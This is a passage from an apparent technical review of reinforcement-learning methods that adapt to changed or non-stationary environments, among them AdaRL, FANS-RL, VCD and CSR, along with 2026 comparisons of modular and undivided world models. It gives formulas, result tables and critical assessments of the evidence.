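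The recursion leaves out the observation's change factor, θᵒ, because an observation has no effect on future reward. Huang and colleagues conclude that if only the observation function changes, the best policy stays the same. For example, if the colours in Cartpole change, the agent still has to estimate θᵒ to infer the state from the new images, but it can then balance the pole as before.

This conclusion is correct if the agent can recover the state from its signals. If it can't, the reliability of the signals can affect what it should do. For example, in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998), an agent faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. Opening the correct door earns 10 points and opening the tiger's door loses 100. The agent can give up 1 point to listen, which correctly indicates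 the tiger's side 85 per cent of the time. After the agent opens a door, the tiger moves to a random side and the game starts again.

If each signal has accuracy p, and the agent has heard the tiger m more times on one side than on the other, its belief that the tiger is on that side is

pᵐ / (pᵐ + (1 − p)ᵐ)

With 85 per cent accuracy, two agreeing signals give a belief of 97 per cent. Kaelbling and colleagues found that the best policy is to listen until one side leads by two and then open the other door. When they reduced the accuracy to 65 per cent, the best policy was to wait for a lead of five. At 60 per cent accuracy, the agent would need nine agreeing signals to reach 97 per cent.

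Only the observation function differs between these versions. An agent that kept the rule of two at 65 per cent accuracy would choose the correct door only about 78 per cent of the time and lose an average of about 15 points per door, plus the points deducted for listening.

A policy that takes the agent's belief as its input, instead of the signals, still needs θᵒ as well, because the best action can differ even when the belief is the same. Suppose a tip has made the agent 94 per cent sure of the tiger's position, and the discount factor is 0.9. The agent should give up 1 point to listen before it opens a door if listening is perfectly accurate, but it should open a door at once if listening gives no information.

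The second office's faulty light could have a similar effect. Suppose machine 2 is down on 10 per cent of steps, and its light is always red when it is down. If the light in the first office is also red on 5 per cent of the other steps, a red light there means a 69 per cent chance that the machine is down. If the rate of false alarms in the second office is 20 per cent, the chance is 36 per cent. An administrator who can reboot only one machine per step might act on one red light in the first office but wait for two in the second.

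AdaRL also draws one sample from its estimate of the state and gives that to the policy, so the policy has no direct measure of how uncertain the estimate is. In the tiger problem, an agent that took such a sample as the truth would open a door immediately.

Huang and colleagues apply their conclusion to image noise as well as colour, but it seems less safe for noise. When they trained agents directly on Cartpole images, the average score was 8,640.5 with a noise variance of 0.5 and 4,465.2 with a variance of 2.75. If the agents could recover the state equally well from both kinds of image, the scores should have been similar, although heavy noise may also have slowed training. These results suggest that the noise hid information the agents needed, though they don't prove that the best policy was different.

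State variables that affect only the signals raise the same problem. Suppose a status light sometimes gets stuck on red. Whether the light is stuck has no path to future reward, so AdaRL's rule drops that variable, but an administrator who relies on the light would want to know. A later method, from *Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Causality-Guided Self-Adaptive Representations* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2024), uses a broader rule that keeps any state variable that affects the observation, the reward or another state variable.

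### How many source environments does it take?

Huang and colleagues also bound the error that the method can make in a new environment. The error is the gap between the estimated and the best possible value of a state, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose there are n source environments, with mₖ samples from environment k. With probability at least 1 − δ,

average error in a new environment ≤ average training error

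  + average over k of √( (D + ln(2nmₖ/δ)) / (2(mₖ − 1)) )

  + √( (D + ln(2n/δ)) / (2(n − 1)) )

This is a PAC-Bayes bound, a guarantee that depends on how much the learner's beliefs change when it sees data. D measures that change as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the learner's distributions over the change factors before and after training. If the components of θ are independent, D is a sum with one term per component, so a low-dimensional θ usually gives a smaller bound.

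The middle line shrinks as the agent collects more samples from each source environment, and the last line shrinks as it trains in more environments. Extra samples can't make up for a lack of environments. In the most favourable case, where D is zero, with δ = 0.05, five environments and 10,000 samples from each, the middle line is about 0.03 but the last line is about 0.81. The error can't exceed 1, so this guarantees very little. Reducing the last line to 0.1 would take about 500 environments.

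The bound also assumes that the source and target environments are independent draws from the same distribution. The experiments used hand-picked environments, with some targets deliberately placed outside the training range. The main evidence for AdaRL is therefore its test scores.

### Cartpole and Pong

The tests date from 2021 and use the games described earlier. In the main comparisons, AdaRL had 50 samples from each target environment, and the researchers averaged the final scores over 30 runs with different random seeds. They compared it with several alternatives:

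- The "oracle" trained entirely in the target environment.
- The non-transfer agent pooled the data from all the source environments and learned one fixed model.
- Other transfer methods had the same number of target samples as AdaRL. Two of them, CAVIA and PEARL, also adapt only a small set of numbers, but they don't divide the model into modules.
- A version of AdaRL without masks assumed that every arrow was present.

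The table shows selected average scores. In these Cartpole tests, the agents observed the true state, and in Pong they saw images. The figures after ± are standard deviations.

| Target environment | Oracle | AdaRL | AdaRL without masks | Best other transfer method | Non-transfer agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, gravity 15 (inside the training range) | 2,486.1 | 2,217.6 ± 981.5 | 1,940.5 ± 841.7 | 1,647.4 | 1,098.5 |
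| Cartpole, gravity 55 (outside) | 693.9 | 508.3 ± 138.2 | 439.5 ± 157.8 | 434.5 | 204.6 |
| Pong, yellow background | 19.35 | 19.14 ± 1.05 | 18.52 ± 1.41 | 19.02 | 8.53 |
| Pong, turned 90 degrees | 18.65 | 18.97 ± 2.00 | 14.27 ± 1.93 | 15.79 | 6.18 |
| Pong, turned 270 degrees | 19.86 | 15.75 ± 3.80 | 12.67 ± 2.49 | 10.82 | 6.40 |

AdaRL had the highest average of the transfer methods in every row, but its scores often varied widely between runs. At gravity 15, its standard deviation was 44 per cent of its average, and its advantages over CAVIA, PEARL and the version without masks were not statistically significant. The evidence for the masks is stronger across the whole set of tests. With 50 samples, AdaRL was significantly better with masks than without them in 15 of 20 tests with changed dynamics or images.

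AdaRL fell further below the oracle when the target lay outside the training range. It reached 89 per cent of the oracle's score at gravity 15, inside the range, and 73 per cent at gravity 55, outside it. When the cart's mass changed, it reached 84 per cent inside the range and 71 per cent outside. With 10,000 target samples, its score at gravity 55 rose to 604.8, which closed about half the gap to the oracle. The rest of the gap probably comes from the policy, which had never trained with gravity above 40. The theory specifies which inputs a policy needs, but it doesn't guarantee that a network trained on five values of gravity will choose good actions at a new value.

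Huang and colleagues say that AdaRL's advantage is larger with fewer samples. For the benefit of masks, the pattern is less clear. These are the average scores for Pong turned 270 degrees:

| Target samples | With masks | Without masks |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12.70 | 11.92 |
| 50 | 15.75 | 12.67 |
| 10,000 | 17.93 | 17.25 |

The masks made the largest difference at 50 samples and little difference at 20 or 10,000. This may be because 20 samples are too few to estimate θ well in either version, while 10,000 are enough even without the graph.

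### What the rotated and rescored games test

In the rotation experiments, the lower score at 270 degrees is weak evidence about extrapolation. The agent trained with the screen at 0 and 180 degrees, and the researchers count 90 degrees as inside the training range and 270 as outside it, but on a circle both are halfway between the training angles. With 50 samples, the estimated change factors for both targets also lay between those of the source environments. Two source environments are far too few for the error bound, whose last line alone is about 1.5 in this case.

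Huang and colleagues treat rotation as a change in dynamics, so θˢ is an input to the policy. If the state variables were positions on the table, the same policy would work at every angle, and the agent would only have to learn to interpret the rotated image. The test can't show whether AdaRL lost points because it misjudged the positions of the ball and paddle or because its policy chose bad actions. It does show that the model can handle images quite unlike those it trained on.

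The tests with new scoring rules have a different problem. In the group with higher rewards for hits near the paddle's edge, the environments differ only in the multiplier k₁, so if the agent earns nothing else, one policy is best for all of them, as with machine 2's pay. The non-transfer agent should then have done well, but at k₁ = 0.5 it scored 3.19, compared with 5.81 for AdaRL and 7.98 for the oracle. Its low score may be due more to training difficulties than to a need to adapt. AdaRL's score rose to 7.69 with 10,000 samples, perhaps because few of the first 50 included a hit.

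A simulated running robot called Cheetah provides a better test of changed rewards. Its reward is the negative of the gap between its speed and a target speed, so a new target requires different behaviour. AdaRL trained on 20 target speeds and then used 50,000 samples from the new task. It scored −81.7, better than CAVIA (−86.5) and another transfer method, MAML (−89.8), but it used a thousand times as many samples from the new task as in the main tests.

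### A later test of AdaRL

Yang and colleagues, two of whom also worked on AdaRL, later used AdaRL as a baseline for their own method. In their version of Cartpole, the agent saw images and the environments arrived one after another. After training in one environment, AdaRL moved to a second with a different gravity and cart mass. It scored 468.0 out of a maximum of 500 there, but needed about 4,000 steps to adapt.

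That is many more than 50 samples, and one likely reason is that AdaRL had only one earlier environment to learn from. With a single source, the model has no examples of how θ varies, and the policy has not been trained to respond to those variations. In the original tests, AdaRL's ability to adapt quickly depended on having trained in environments that differed in the same way as the target.

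## What if the environment keeps changing or gains new variables?

AdaRL's change factors stay constant within an environment, so an agent can estimate them once and rely on them. But a machine can wear out while the administrator is using it, and an office can gain equipment that the original model left out. The agent can also miss a change because its current behaviour never reveals it.

### Predicting the next change

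Suppose machine 3's chance of continuing to work falls by 0.01 every week. An agent that averages its records from the last ten weeks will overestimate next week's chance by about 0.055. An agent that has learned the trend can correct for it in advance.

Feng and colleagues add trends of this kind to AdaRL's equations. In their model, called a factored non-stationary MDP, each change factor has its own rule:

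θⱼ,ₜ = g( c(θ→θⱼ) ⊙ θₜ₋₁, noise )

The mask c(θ→θⱼ) marks which change factors affect the next value of factor j. The state and reward functions take θₜ as an input instead of a constant θₖ. A change factor therefore works much like a state variable that the agent can't see. But the rule for θ does not include the agent's actions, so it can't describe wear caused by frequent reboots. A modeller would have to make that wear a state variable.

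Because the rule uses only the previous θ, θ has to contain everything needed to predict its next value. In one experiment, the wind strength in episode i is 10 + 10 sin(0.5i). When the strength is 10, it could be 14.8 or 5.2 in the next episode, so θ needs a second number to record whether the wind is strengthening or weakening. An agent that assumed the wind would stay the same as in the last episode would be off by up to about 5.

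FANS-RL, the method built on this model, collects some initial data, learns the masks and then keeps them fixed. It then alternates between updating the rest of the model and improving the policy. When the agent acts, it predicts the current θ from the previous one and gives the prediction to the policy. During training, a second network estimates θ from the agent's recent experience, and a penalty keeps the predictions close to these estimates.

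### Smooth and sudden changes

For smooth changes, FANS-RL updates θ at every step and penalizes large changes in θ from one step to the next. A trend can continue across episodes. When an episode ends, the robot returns to its starting position, but the agent begins the next episode with its last estimate of θ.

For sudden changes, θ stays constant between jumps, and the agent updates it only when a jump occurs. FANS-RL receives the jump times as input rather than detecting them. The jumps must occur either between episodes or at the same steps in every episode.

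This is a strong assumption. It would suit an office where a technician adjusts the machines on the first of each month, but not one where a machine deteriorates without warning. An agent without a timetable could use the smooth version, although the penalty on large differences would probably slow its response to a jump. It could also test for changes first, but it would need data from after the jump.

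### Running robots and a moving target

Feng and colleagues tested FANS-RL mainly on simulated robots. Half-Cheetah, a running robot like the one in AdaRL's tests, ran in episodes of 50 steps. The researchers varied the wind, gravity and target speed, and in one test they disabled a random joint at the start of each episode. For Minitaur, a four-legged robot with eight motors, they varied the mass and target speed.

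The table shows average final returns over ten runs (higher is better). The "oracle" has access to the true changes, while the agent in the last column does not track them. The comparison methods, LILAC, TRIO and VariBAD, do not divide the changes among modules. Of these three, only LILAC could be applied to smooth changes.

| What changes | Oracle | FANS-RL | Best rival | No tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
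| Half-Cheetah: wind, between episodes | −24.4 | −32.6 | −70.1 | −113.4 |
| Half-Cheetah: wind, within episodes | −48.2 | −54.0 | −65.1 | −107.5 |
| Half-Cheetah: wind, smoothly | −12.3 | −24.8 | −58.4 | −112.0 |
| Half-Cheetah: target speed, between episodes | −10.9 | −38.7 | −53.1 | −131.5 |
| Half-Cheetah: wind and target speed, between episodes | −15.2 | −36.2 | −38.6 | −105.3 |
| Minitaur: mass, smoothly | 31.3 | 6.3 | −5.5 | −6.1 |
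| Minitaur: mass, within episodes | 44.9 | 20.2 | 8.5 | −9.6 |
| Minitaur: mass and target speed, between episodes | 43.0 | 40.2 | 21.5 | −8.7 |

In every row, FANS-RL had the best average of the methods without access to the true changes. It closed about 91 per cent of the gap between the agent with no tracking and the oracle when the wind changed between episodes, but only a third of the gap when Minitaur's mass changed smoothly.

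Results are mixed on whether separate change factors help most when dynamics and rewards change together. In Minitaur, FANS-RL nearly matched the oracle. In Half-Cheetah, its lead over LILAC and VariBAD was not statistically significant. The researchers report that FANS-RL did better than its rivals in Half-Cheetah when wind, gravity and target speed all changed at once.

In Sawyer-Peg, a robot arm must insert a peg into a target using only camera images. It earns a point for each step the peg is within a small distance of the target. FANS-RL's best average return was 18.01, compared with 12.45 for the next best method, ZeUS. The other methods' scores came from the earlier ZeUS paper, so this was not a side-by-side test. The simulator also picks the target's position at random before each episode, so there is no trend to predict. The advantage must have come from something other than predicting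 a trend, such as a better estimate of the current target.

The researchers removed parts of FANS-RL one at a time to see how much each one helped. The factored representation gave the largest gain, followed by training the model to predict the next state. The penalty on large differences in θ mattered most for changes within episodes. Separate networks for estimating θˢ and θʳ helped when both dynamics and rewards changed.

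The learned change factors also matched the real changes fairly well. FANS-RL learned nearly the same θʳ for episodes with similar target speeds, even when the episodes were far apart in time. The learned values differed more when the target speeds differed more.

Feng and colleagues acknowledge that learning the graph takes a lot of computation, which limits the size of problem that FANS-RL can handle. They also give no guarantee of how well it adapts. The agent can adapt only to the kinds of change it encountered while learning the model, so if only gravity varied during that stage, they expect the agent to do badly when the wind starts to change.

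### Replacing a module

An agent can handle a less familiar change by learning a new module from scratch. Lei, Schölkopf and Posner (2022), in *Variational Causal Dynamics*, propose a method (VCD) that does this only for the modules that need it. For each new environment, the agent learns a mask R with one entry per state variable. An entry of 0 means that it keeps the shared module, and an entry of 1 means that it uses a new one:

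P_new(s′ | s, a) = ∏ᵢ Pᵢ(sᵢ′ | pa(sᵢ′), a)^(1−Rᵢ) × Qᵢ(sᵢ′ | pa(sᵢ′), a)^Rᵢ

Here Pᵢ is the shared module and Qᵢ is its replacement. Anything raised to the power 0 is 1, so only one of the two affects the result. In the second office, R should be (0, 0, 1, 0), because only machine 3 differs.

The agent learns R and the new modules together by maximising

(fit to the new data) − λ × (number of replaced modules)

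The penalty λ stops it from replacing a module because of a few chance failures. Suppose the fit is the log-likelihood and λ is 5. If machine 3's chance of continuing to work has fallen from 0.95 to 0.80, each visit to that row improves the fit of a correct new module relative to the old one by about 0.14 on average. Replacing the module is worthwhile after about 36 visits. If the chance has fallen only to 0.94, it takes about 5,000 visits.

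A replacement module can represent changes that no value of θ would produce, but the agent has to learn the whole module instead of estimating a few numbers. VCD also assumes that the graph and the observation function stay the same, so it could not represent the second office's faulty light.

Lei and colleagues tested VCD on a simulation of four particles that attract or repel one another. They trained it on 2,000 recorded runs from the normal environment and 2,000 from each of five altered ones. The alterations included removing a spring, changing a particle's mass and restricting a particle's movement. VCD had to find the variables itself, either from images or from a mixture of the particles' coordinates.

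The researchers then restricted the movement of particle 1 in a way that had not occurred in training. With the mixed coordinates, VCD needed only one run from the new environment to identify the single variable that had changed, the particle's vertical position. With little data, it also predicted the particles' movements much more accurately than two versions of RSSM, a model without separate modules. Both versions of RSSM overfitted the small datasets, and all the models improved with more data.

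This is good evidence that an agent can find and relearn one module quickly when a single mechanism has changed. But the environments had no rewards, so the experiment doesn't show whether VCD would help an agent choose better actions.

### Adding variables to the model

Sometimes the model lacks a necessary variable. Suppose a new office has an air conditioner that occasionally fails, and every machine becomes less reliable while the air conditioner is off. No constant θ can describe machines that are reliable on some steps and unreliable on others. Replacing the machines' modules wouldn't help much either, because the new modules would still have no input for the air conditioner.

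CSR, the method of Yang and colleagues, is designed for such cases. It has three steps:

1. The agent re-estimates θ for the new task and keeps everything else in the model fixed. If the model then predicts the next image well enough, the agent treats the change as a shift in existing modules and keeps its old policy, with the new θ as input.
2. If the predictions are still poor, the agent adds state variables, trains the new parts of the model and adjusts the policy.
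3. The agent prunes the model by ignoring variables that have no arrow to the image, the reward or another state variable. It can bring them back for a later task.

The threshold for "well enough" is the model's final prediction error on the first task, so nobody has to set it by hand. The agent decides how many variables to add by trying different numbers and scoring each by the reduction in prediction error, minus 0.01 per added variable. This worked better than adding a random or fixed number, but it was slow because the agent had to train a model for each number it tried.

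The CartPole test that showed AdaRL adapting slowly was part of a series of four tasks. On the first task, CSR and two of its rivals reached the maximum score of 500. One of these was AdaRL, and the other was Dreamer, which learns a model without masks or change factors. The average scores on the later tasks were:

| What is new | Dreamer | AdaRL | CSR | Steps CSR needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity and cart mass | 397.6 | 468.0 | 500.0 | 2,000 |
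| Friction between cart and track | 311.6 | 410.0 | 500.0 | 4,000 |
| Six possible pushes instead of two | 356.3 | 407.5 | 500.0 | 10,000 |

CSR needed 50,000 steps to learn the first task, so it saved a great deal of training on the others.

The friction changed every five steps and did not depend on the agent's actions. Feng and colleagues would call it a change factor with its own rule, while Yang and colleagues call it a new state variable. The two descriptions are nearly equivalent, and the practical difference is that CSR can add the variable after training has begun. Colours on the track showed the current friction, which made the test easier. One of the paper's theorems on identifying new variables likewise assumes that the current image and reward determine the variables' values. This would not hold for an air conditioner that the cameras can't see.

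CoinRun is a platform game in which the agent has to reach a coin. The agents trained on 500 easy levels and then moved to harder ones with enemies they had never seen. CSR learned faster and scored higher than the other methods. Its model reproduced the new enemies in its images, while the Dreamer and AdaRL models did not.

Yang and colleagues also tested CSR on five Atari games, each with a series of four randomly chosen modes and difficulty levels. CSR had the highest average score in all five. In Alien it scored 1,586.9, against 1,147.5 for AdaRL, the next best. In Bank Heist, Gopher and Pong, its lead over Dreamer was smaller than the spread in Dreamer's scores, and there were only five runs. When they removed CSR's masks, it learned the Atari games more slowly and scored lower.

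A large prediction error means only that changing θ was not enough. The environment may have a new variable, but the graph could also lack an arrow, or a module could have changed in an unfamiliar way. The researchers acknowledge that new modes in Atari usually change how the game behaves without adding new objects. When they switched off the variables that CSR had added in Crazy Climber, most of the buildings remained in the model's images but the climber disappeared, even though it had been in the game from the start. CSR also added an average of four variables in CartPole, where friction was the only new quantity. The extra variables may still improve the agent's performance, but an engineer should be careful about reading them as a list of what is new in the environment.

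### Finding faults before the next task

All these methods work only if the change affects the agent's data. Suppose the reboot switch for machine 4 breaks while the administrator's policy never reboots that machine. The log has exactly the same probability as it would with a working switch, so no statistical test can find the fault, however long the log is, until the administrator tries the switch.

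*Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (Nguyen and Huynh, 2026) studies this problem in simulated robots. One motor loses strength, but the robot's current task doesn't use that motor. The agent has to find the fault and prepare for it before it knows its next task.

The method uses a set of short test movements, each aimed at one motor. It compares the robot's response with two predictions, one for a healthy motor and one for a weak motor, and updates the probability of a fault in each motor. It then picks the next test by how much the test should reduce the expected loss from a wrong diagnosis, relative to the penalty for running it. The agent also uses the responses to help estimate how much strength the motor has lost, but only those that point to a fault.

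The agent then multiplies its commands to the motor by

c = E[G] / E[G²]

where G is the motor's remaining strength as a fraction of normal. If the agent is certain that G is 0.35, it multiplies the commands by about 2.9, up to the motor's limit. If it thinks that 0.35 and 1 are equally likely, it multiplies them by only 1.2, because a large correction would be harmful if the motor were healthy.

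In the main tests, a faulty motor had 35 per cent of its normal strength. The agent could run one test every five rounds, and the fault appeared between 15 and 35 rounds before the next task. That left time for only about three to seven tests. Detection rates depended heavily on the robot:

| Robot | Motors that might fail | Faults detected | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 1 | 99.5% | 99.5% |
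| Hopper | 2 | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Half-Cheetah | 5 | 75.0% | 33.5% |
| Walker2d | 5 | 73.5% | 77.0% |
| Ant | 7 | 55.5% | 32.5% |
| Humanoid | 16 | 16.5% | 24.0% |

Humanoid has 16 motors, and the agent could run at most about seven tests, so it could not test every motor. Across four of the robots, including Humanoid, detection rose from 19.8 per cent when the agent had time for two tests after the fault to 68.9 per cent when it had time for six.

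Across Ant, Half-Cheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, the method detected 75.6 per cent of faults, with an average delay of 14.9 rounds, or about three tests. The best rival figures were 59.5 per cent and 17.0 rounds. Nguyen and Huynh set the alarm threshold using 2,000 simulated trials with healthy robots, aiming for a false alarm in no more than 5 per cent of healthy trials. The 5 per cent is a design target, not a rate measured in the tests.

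Before each new task, the agent also calculates a lower bound on how well its corrected policy will perform. If the bound is too low, the agent uses a fallback policy instead. The bound is meant to fail at most 10 per cent of the time. On the same four robots it failed 15.4 per cent of the time, which was still the lowest rate of any method tested.

The method assumes that at most one motor is faulty and that the agent has labelled examples of faults to learn from. Each test also starts from a saved position, which is easy to arrange in a simulator but may not be possible for a robot in the middle of a job. The effects of mild faults are still hard to distinguish from noise.

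## Do modular models adapt better than undivided ones?

In an undivided table, a fault in machine 3 alters many entries, and an agent has to relearn each one separately. A neural network without modules is a stronger baseline because it uses the same weights in every state, so a few failures of machine 3 can change its predictions for states it hasn't visited since the fault. Counting table entries can't show whether a modular model would still adapt faster than such a network.

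### What a fair comparison needs

A fair experiment would give both models the same data, including data from before the change. The models should be similar in size, and the researchers should put equal effort into tuning them. The change should be local, because a modular model has no obvious advantage when everything changes at once.

The experiment should also measure recovery, because a high score after a change may only mean that the agent was better to begin with. Suppose a modular agent scores 90 before a change, 60 just after it and 75 after 1,000 more steps, while an undivided agent scores 70, 50 and 70. The modular agent is ahead throughout, but it has regained only half of its loss, while the undivided agent has regained all of it.

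AdaRL's tests with and without masks come fairly close to this standard, since both versions had the same data. The masks usually helped. In FANS-RL, removing the factored representation hurt performance more than removing any other part. But both tests compared the modular method with a reduced version of itself, not with an undivided model designed to adapt quickly. Several such models appeared in 2026.

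### Adapting without changing the weights

In-context adaptation leaves a network's weights fixed. The network receives some transitions from the new environment as an extra input, called the context, and uses them to predict the effects of further actions.

Yan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling to Adapt*, tested this in MechanismGrid, a game in which an agent moves around a 17 × 17 grid with obstacles. Hidden rules change what the commands do. A rotation rule, for example, might make "up" move the agent sideways. The researchers trained the network on environments with one rule each, then tested it on pairs of rules it had never encountered together. It predicted the complete next state correctly 31.6 per cent of the time without context, and 69.3 per cent of the time when given 256 transitions from random actions as context.

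Separate change factors are meant to allow exactly this kind of recombination, yet the network has no change factors and no separate modules for the rules. A further experiment with unseen pairs varied the context to find out what the network was using:

| Context | Next states predicted correctly | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.8% | 7.7% |
| Right rules, same map | 69.1% | 42.3% |
| Right rules, different map | 69.1% | 40.8% |
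| Wrong rules, same map | 22.0% | 2.4% |
| Right rules, actions swapped between records | 40.2% | 7.4% |
| One transition repeated 256 times | 36.8% | 8.2% |

The network evidently relies on what each action did, since it predicts as well with a context from another map as with one from the same map.

More training generally made the context more useful. Between the smallest and largest training budgets, the gain in accuracy from 256 transitions grew by 34.5 percentage points in MechanismGrid and by 75.7 points in KeyDoor, a game with locked doors. But accuracy on unseen pairs in MechanismGrid levelled off near 70 per cent. At the largest budgets, the error in the network's internal predictions for these pairs rose again, even as its training error fell. The gain in goal completion peaked at 45.9 points and then dropped to 26.6. Yan and colleagues call this compositional overfitting. The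 results at each budget come from a single training run, so some of the rises and falls may be due to chance.

The test meets the requirement for local changes well, because each environment differs by one or two rules. It shows that an undivided network can recombine rules, but it doesn't include a modular model, so it can't show which of the two does this better.

### Small corrections to a large model

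Another approach adds a correction to the weights. Palafox and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Amortized Low-Rank Adaptation for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, do this with a method called CLAW. For each layer with weights W₀, it uses

W = W₀ + AB

where A and B are thin matrices, together known as a low-rank adapter. In a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, W₀ has 262,144 entries, while A and B at rank 16 have 16,384 in total. The correction contains relatively few numbers, but it can alter every weight in the layer. An edit to one module is small in a different way, because it leaves the other modules alone.

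A second network, the hypernetwork, generates A and B from three episodes of random actions, which last between 7.5 and 75 seconds in total. The tests included walking robots with different motor strengths, robot arms with different goals and a four-legged robot that had to run forwards or backwards. CLAW nearly matched an agent that knew which environment it was in. Agents that adjusted their adapters by gradient descent took much longer to catch up, and in some tests they got worse. After many updates on the same three episodes, they overfitted and their performance collapsed.

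The main weakness of this evidence is that CLAW can generate adapters only for environments from its training, so it has to recognise a familiar environment, which is easier than adapting to a new one. In another test, with two robot bodies, CLAW did better than two in-context methods when the models were of intermediate size. With the largest models, of up to about five million parameters, all three methods performed about equally well. Palafox and Fridovich-Keil explain that these models can represent both environments without any adaptation.

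*Few-Shot Residual Adaptation of Pretrained Latent World Models* (Suliga, Vanjani and colleagues, 2026) provides a clearer measure of recovery. A robot pushes a box towards a target, using predictions from a large frozen model of camera images. In one test, a hidden weight shifts the box's centre of mass, and in another, a cloth under half of the track changes the friction. The agent learns small corrections inside the frozen model and another at its output, using only its own prediction errors from three episodes. Together, the corrections add 4.5 per cent to the size of the predictor.

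| Test | Success before the change | After the change | After three episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, centre of mass | 85.3% | 0% | 56.7% |
| Real robot, centre of mass | 86.7% | 0% | 90.0% |
| Real robot, friction | 86.7% | 3.3% | 100.0% |

On the real robot, the three episodes contained just 24 images per camera view. Each success rate comes from only 30 runs. Retraining all of the predictor's weights on the same data also reached 100 per cent success after the friction changed, but only 20 per cent after the centre of mass shifted.

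When the researchers returned the simulated box to normal, the corrected model did worse than the original, succeeding 54 per cent of the time compared with 85.3 per cent. An agent could restore its old performance by switching the corrections off, since the original weights are intact, but it would have to detect that the box had changed back.

Suliga and colleagues also found that prediction error can be a poor guide to recovery. Corrections learned on the normal box removed most of the prediction error that corrections learned on the altered box removed. But they led to 6 per cent success with the altered box, compared with 72 per cent for the corrections learned on it. Comparing modular and undivided models only on prediction error could therefore give the wrong answer about which adapts better.

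### Learning the rules of a new game

Onoda, Kawano and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?*, measure adaptation one rule at a time. They use ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple video games whose rules a player has to discover. One rule might be that a certain tile rotates any object placed on it. Most of the screen stays the same between steps, and copying the last image gets 98.8 per cent of the cells right. Overall accuracy is therefore uninformative, so they score only the cells that each rule changes and plot accuracy against the number of times the rule has already taken effect.

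The WARC network has 35 million parameters and no separate modules for the rules. It trains on some of the games, then updates all its weights after every step of a new one. A rule counts as learned once the network's average accuracy on it reaches 70 per cent and stays there. Of 69 rules in 20 games, WARC learned about one in five within ten exposures, half within 36 and 62 per cent within 100. It failed to learn 31 per cent. It failed to learn 96 per cent when it did not update its weights during the new game, and 76 per cent when it had not trained on other games.

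In another test, the researchers removed from the update data every step on which a given rule operated. WARC's accuracy on that rule stayed close to that of a network with no updates. Updating on the other rules evidently did little to help WARC learn the missing one.

WARC's predictions also improved play, raising a simple exploring program's efficiency score from 0.17 to 0.52 out of 100. With perfect predictions, the same program scored only 1.44, so most of its remaining difficulty lay in finding and pursuing the goal.

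Every game was new to the network, so these tests did not measure adaptation to local changes. To test that with the same scoring method, researchers could change one rule of a familiar game and count how many exposures a modular model and an undivided model each need to learn the new rule. They could also check whether accuracy on the other rules falls in the meantime.

### Reusing a background module

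On the modular side, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *BRICKS-WM*, divide a model into an agent module, for the robot's body, and a background module, for everything else. The two communicate through a short list of numbers z, the interface:

P(agent′ | agent, a) × P(z | agent′, a) × P

The background module receives neither the action nor the state of the robot's body, so in principle it can work with a different robot. For a new task, the researchers froze the core of the background module and trained a new agent module from scratch, along with a small adapter for z. They compared the results with DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, two undivided models. These are some of the average scores after 500,000 steps in the new task:

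| Old task → new task | BRICKS-WM | DreamerV3 | TD-MPC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker: walk → run | 746 ± 4 | 636 ± 113 | 662 ± 20 |
| Walker: run → walk | 940 ± 9 | 958 ± 12 | 952 ± 10 |
| Walker walk → Cheetah run | 722 ± 78 | 821 ± 56 | 455 ± 58 |
| Walker walk → Hopper hop | 321 ± 100 | 281 ± 42 | 194 ± 20 |
| Cheetah run → Walker run | 318 ± 23 | 636 ± 113 | 662 ± 20 |

Zhang and colleagues tried 12 transfers, and BRICKS-WM had a higher average score than DreamerV3 in two of them. One was the transfer to Hopper, where its lead was smaller than the spread in its scores.

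The comparison is also unequal because BRICKS-WM had already trained on the old task, while the undivided models started untrained. The clearest gain came when the walker switched from walking to running. The body and physics stay the same, so an undivided model could reuse everything it had learned about them. The natural baseline would have been DreamerV3 trained first on walking and then on running, but the experiments didn't include it.

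The design also assumes that the background affects the robot's body only indirectly, through the camera images from which the model infers the body's state. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may limit the design when the body and background strongly affect each other, as when a robot leans on an object that pushes back.

### Separating what matters to the reward

*CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026) starts with a trained undivided model of 350 million parameters. It converts the model's description of each image into four groups of numbers, according to whether the agent can control something and whether that thing affects the reward. It then trains the model further to predict these groups.

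The results depended on what changed. On the scale below, 0 is the score of random actions and 1 is that of an expert.

| What changed | Original model | CausalDreamer |
|---|---|---|
| Background, ball-and-cup task | 0.088 | 0.175 |
| Background, finger task | 0.087 | 0.316 |
| Object to push: a banana instead of a cube | 0.005 | 0.222 |
| Maze layout, first maze | 0.260 | 0.240 |
| Maze layout, second maze | 0.388 | 0.363 |
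| Maze layout, third maze | 0.647 | 0.527 |
| Everything (average of four new environments) | 0.028 | −0.055 |

The gains with new backgrounds are as expected from the design. When the researchers changed only the background, 74 to 79 per cent of the change in the description was in the groups meant for things that don't affect the reward. A new maze is different because its walls determine which routes lead to the goal. The four groups separate relevant from irrelevant information, but they don't give each wall or passage its own module, which may be why they didn't help with new mazes.

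Extra training alone doesn't explain CausalDreamer's advantage on the original tasks. It averaged 0.199, compared with 0.175 for the original model and 0.167 for an undivided model with the same amount of further training. But Jha and colleagues don't report how the undivided model with further training did on the changed tasks, where the comparison matters most here. They also ran only 20 episodes per task, without significance tests.

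None of the agents adapted after the change, so the experiment measures robustness rather than recovery. It also doesn't fully test modular dynamics, because the part of the model that predicts the future is still undivided and lets every group depend on the action.

### Factored inputs and varied training

An earlier study, *Curricula for Learning Robust Policies with Factored State Representations in Changing Environments* (Panayiotou and Simsek, 2024), shows how much the choice of inputs can matter. It used a grid game in which an agent must cross a frozen lake without falling into holes. The grid size, start, goal and holes can all change between episodes. One agent received the whole grid as an image-like array, and the other received a few factored variables. Both used the same learning algorithm, PPO.

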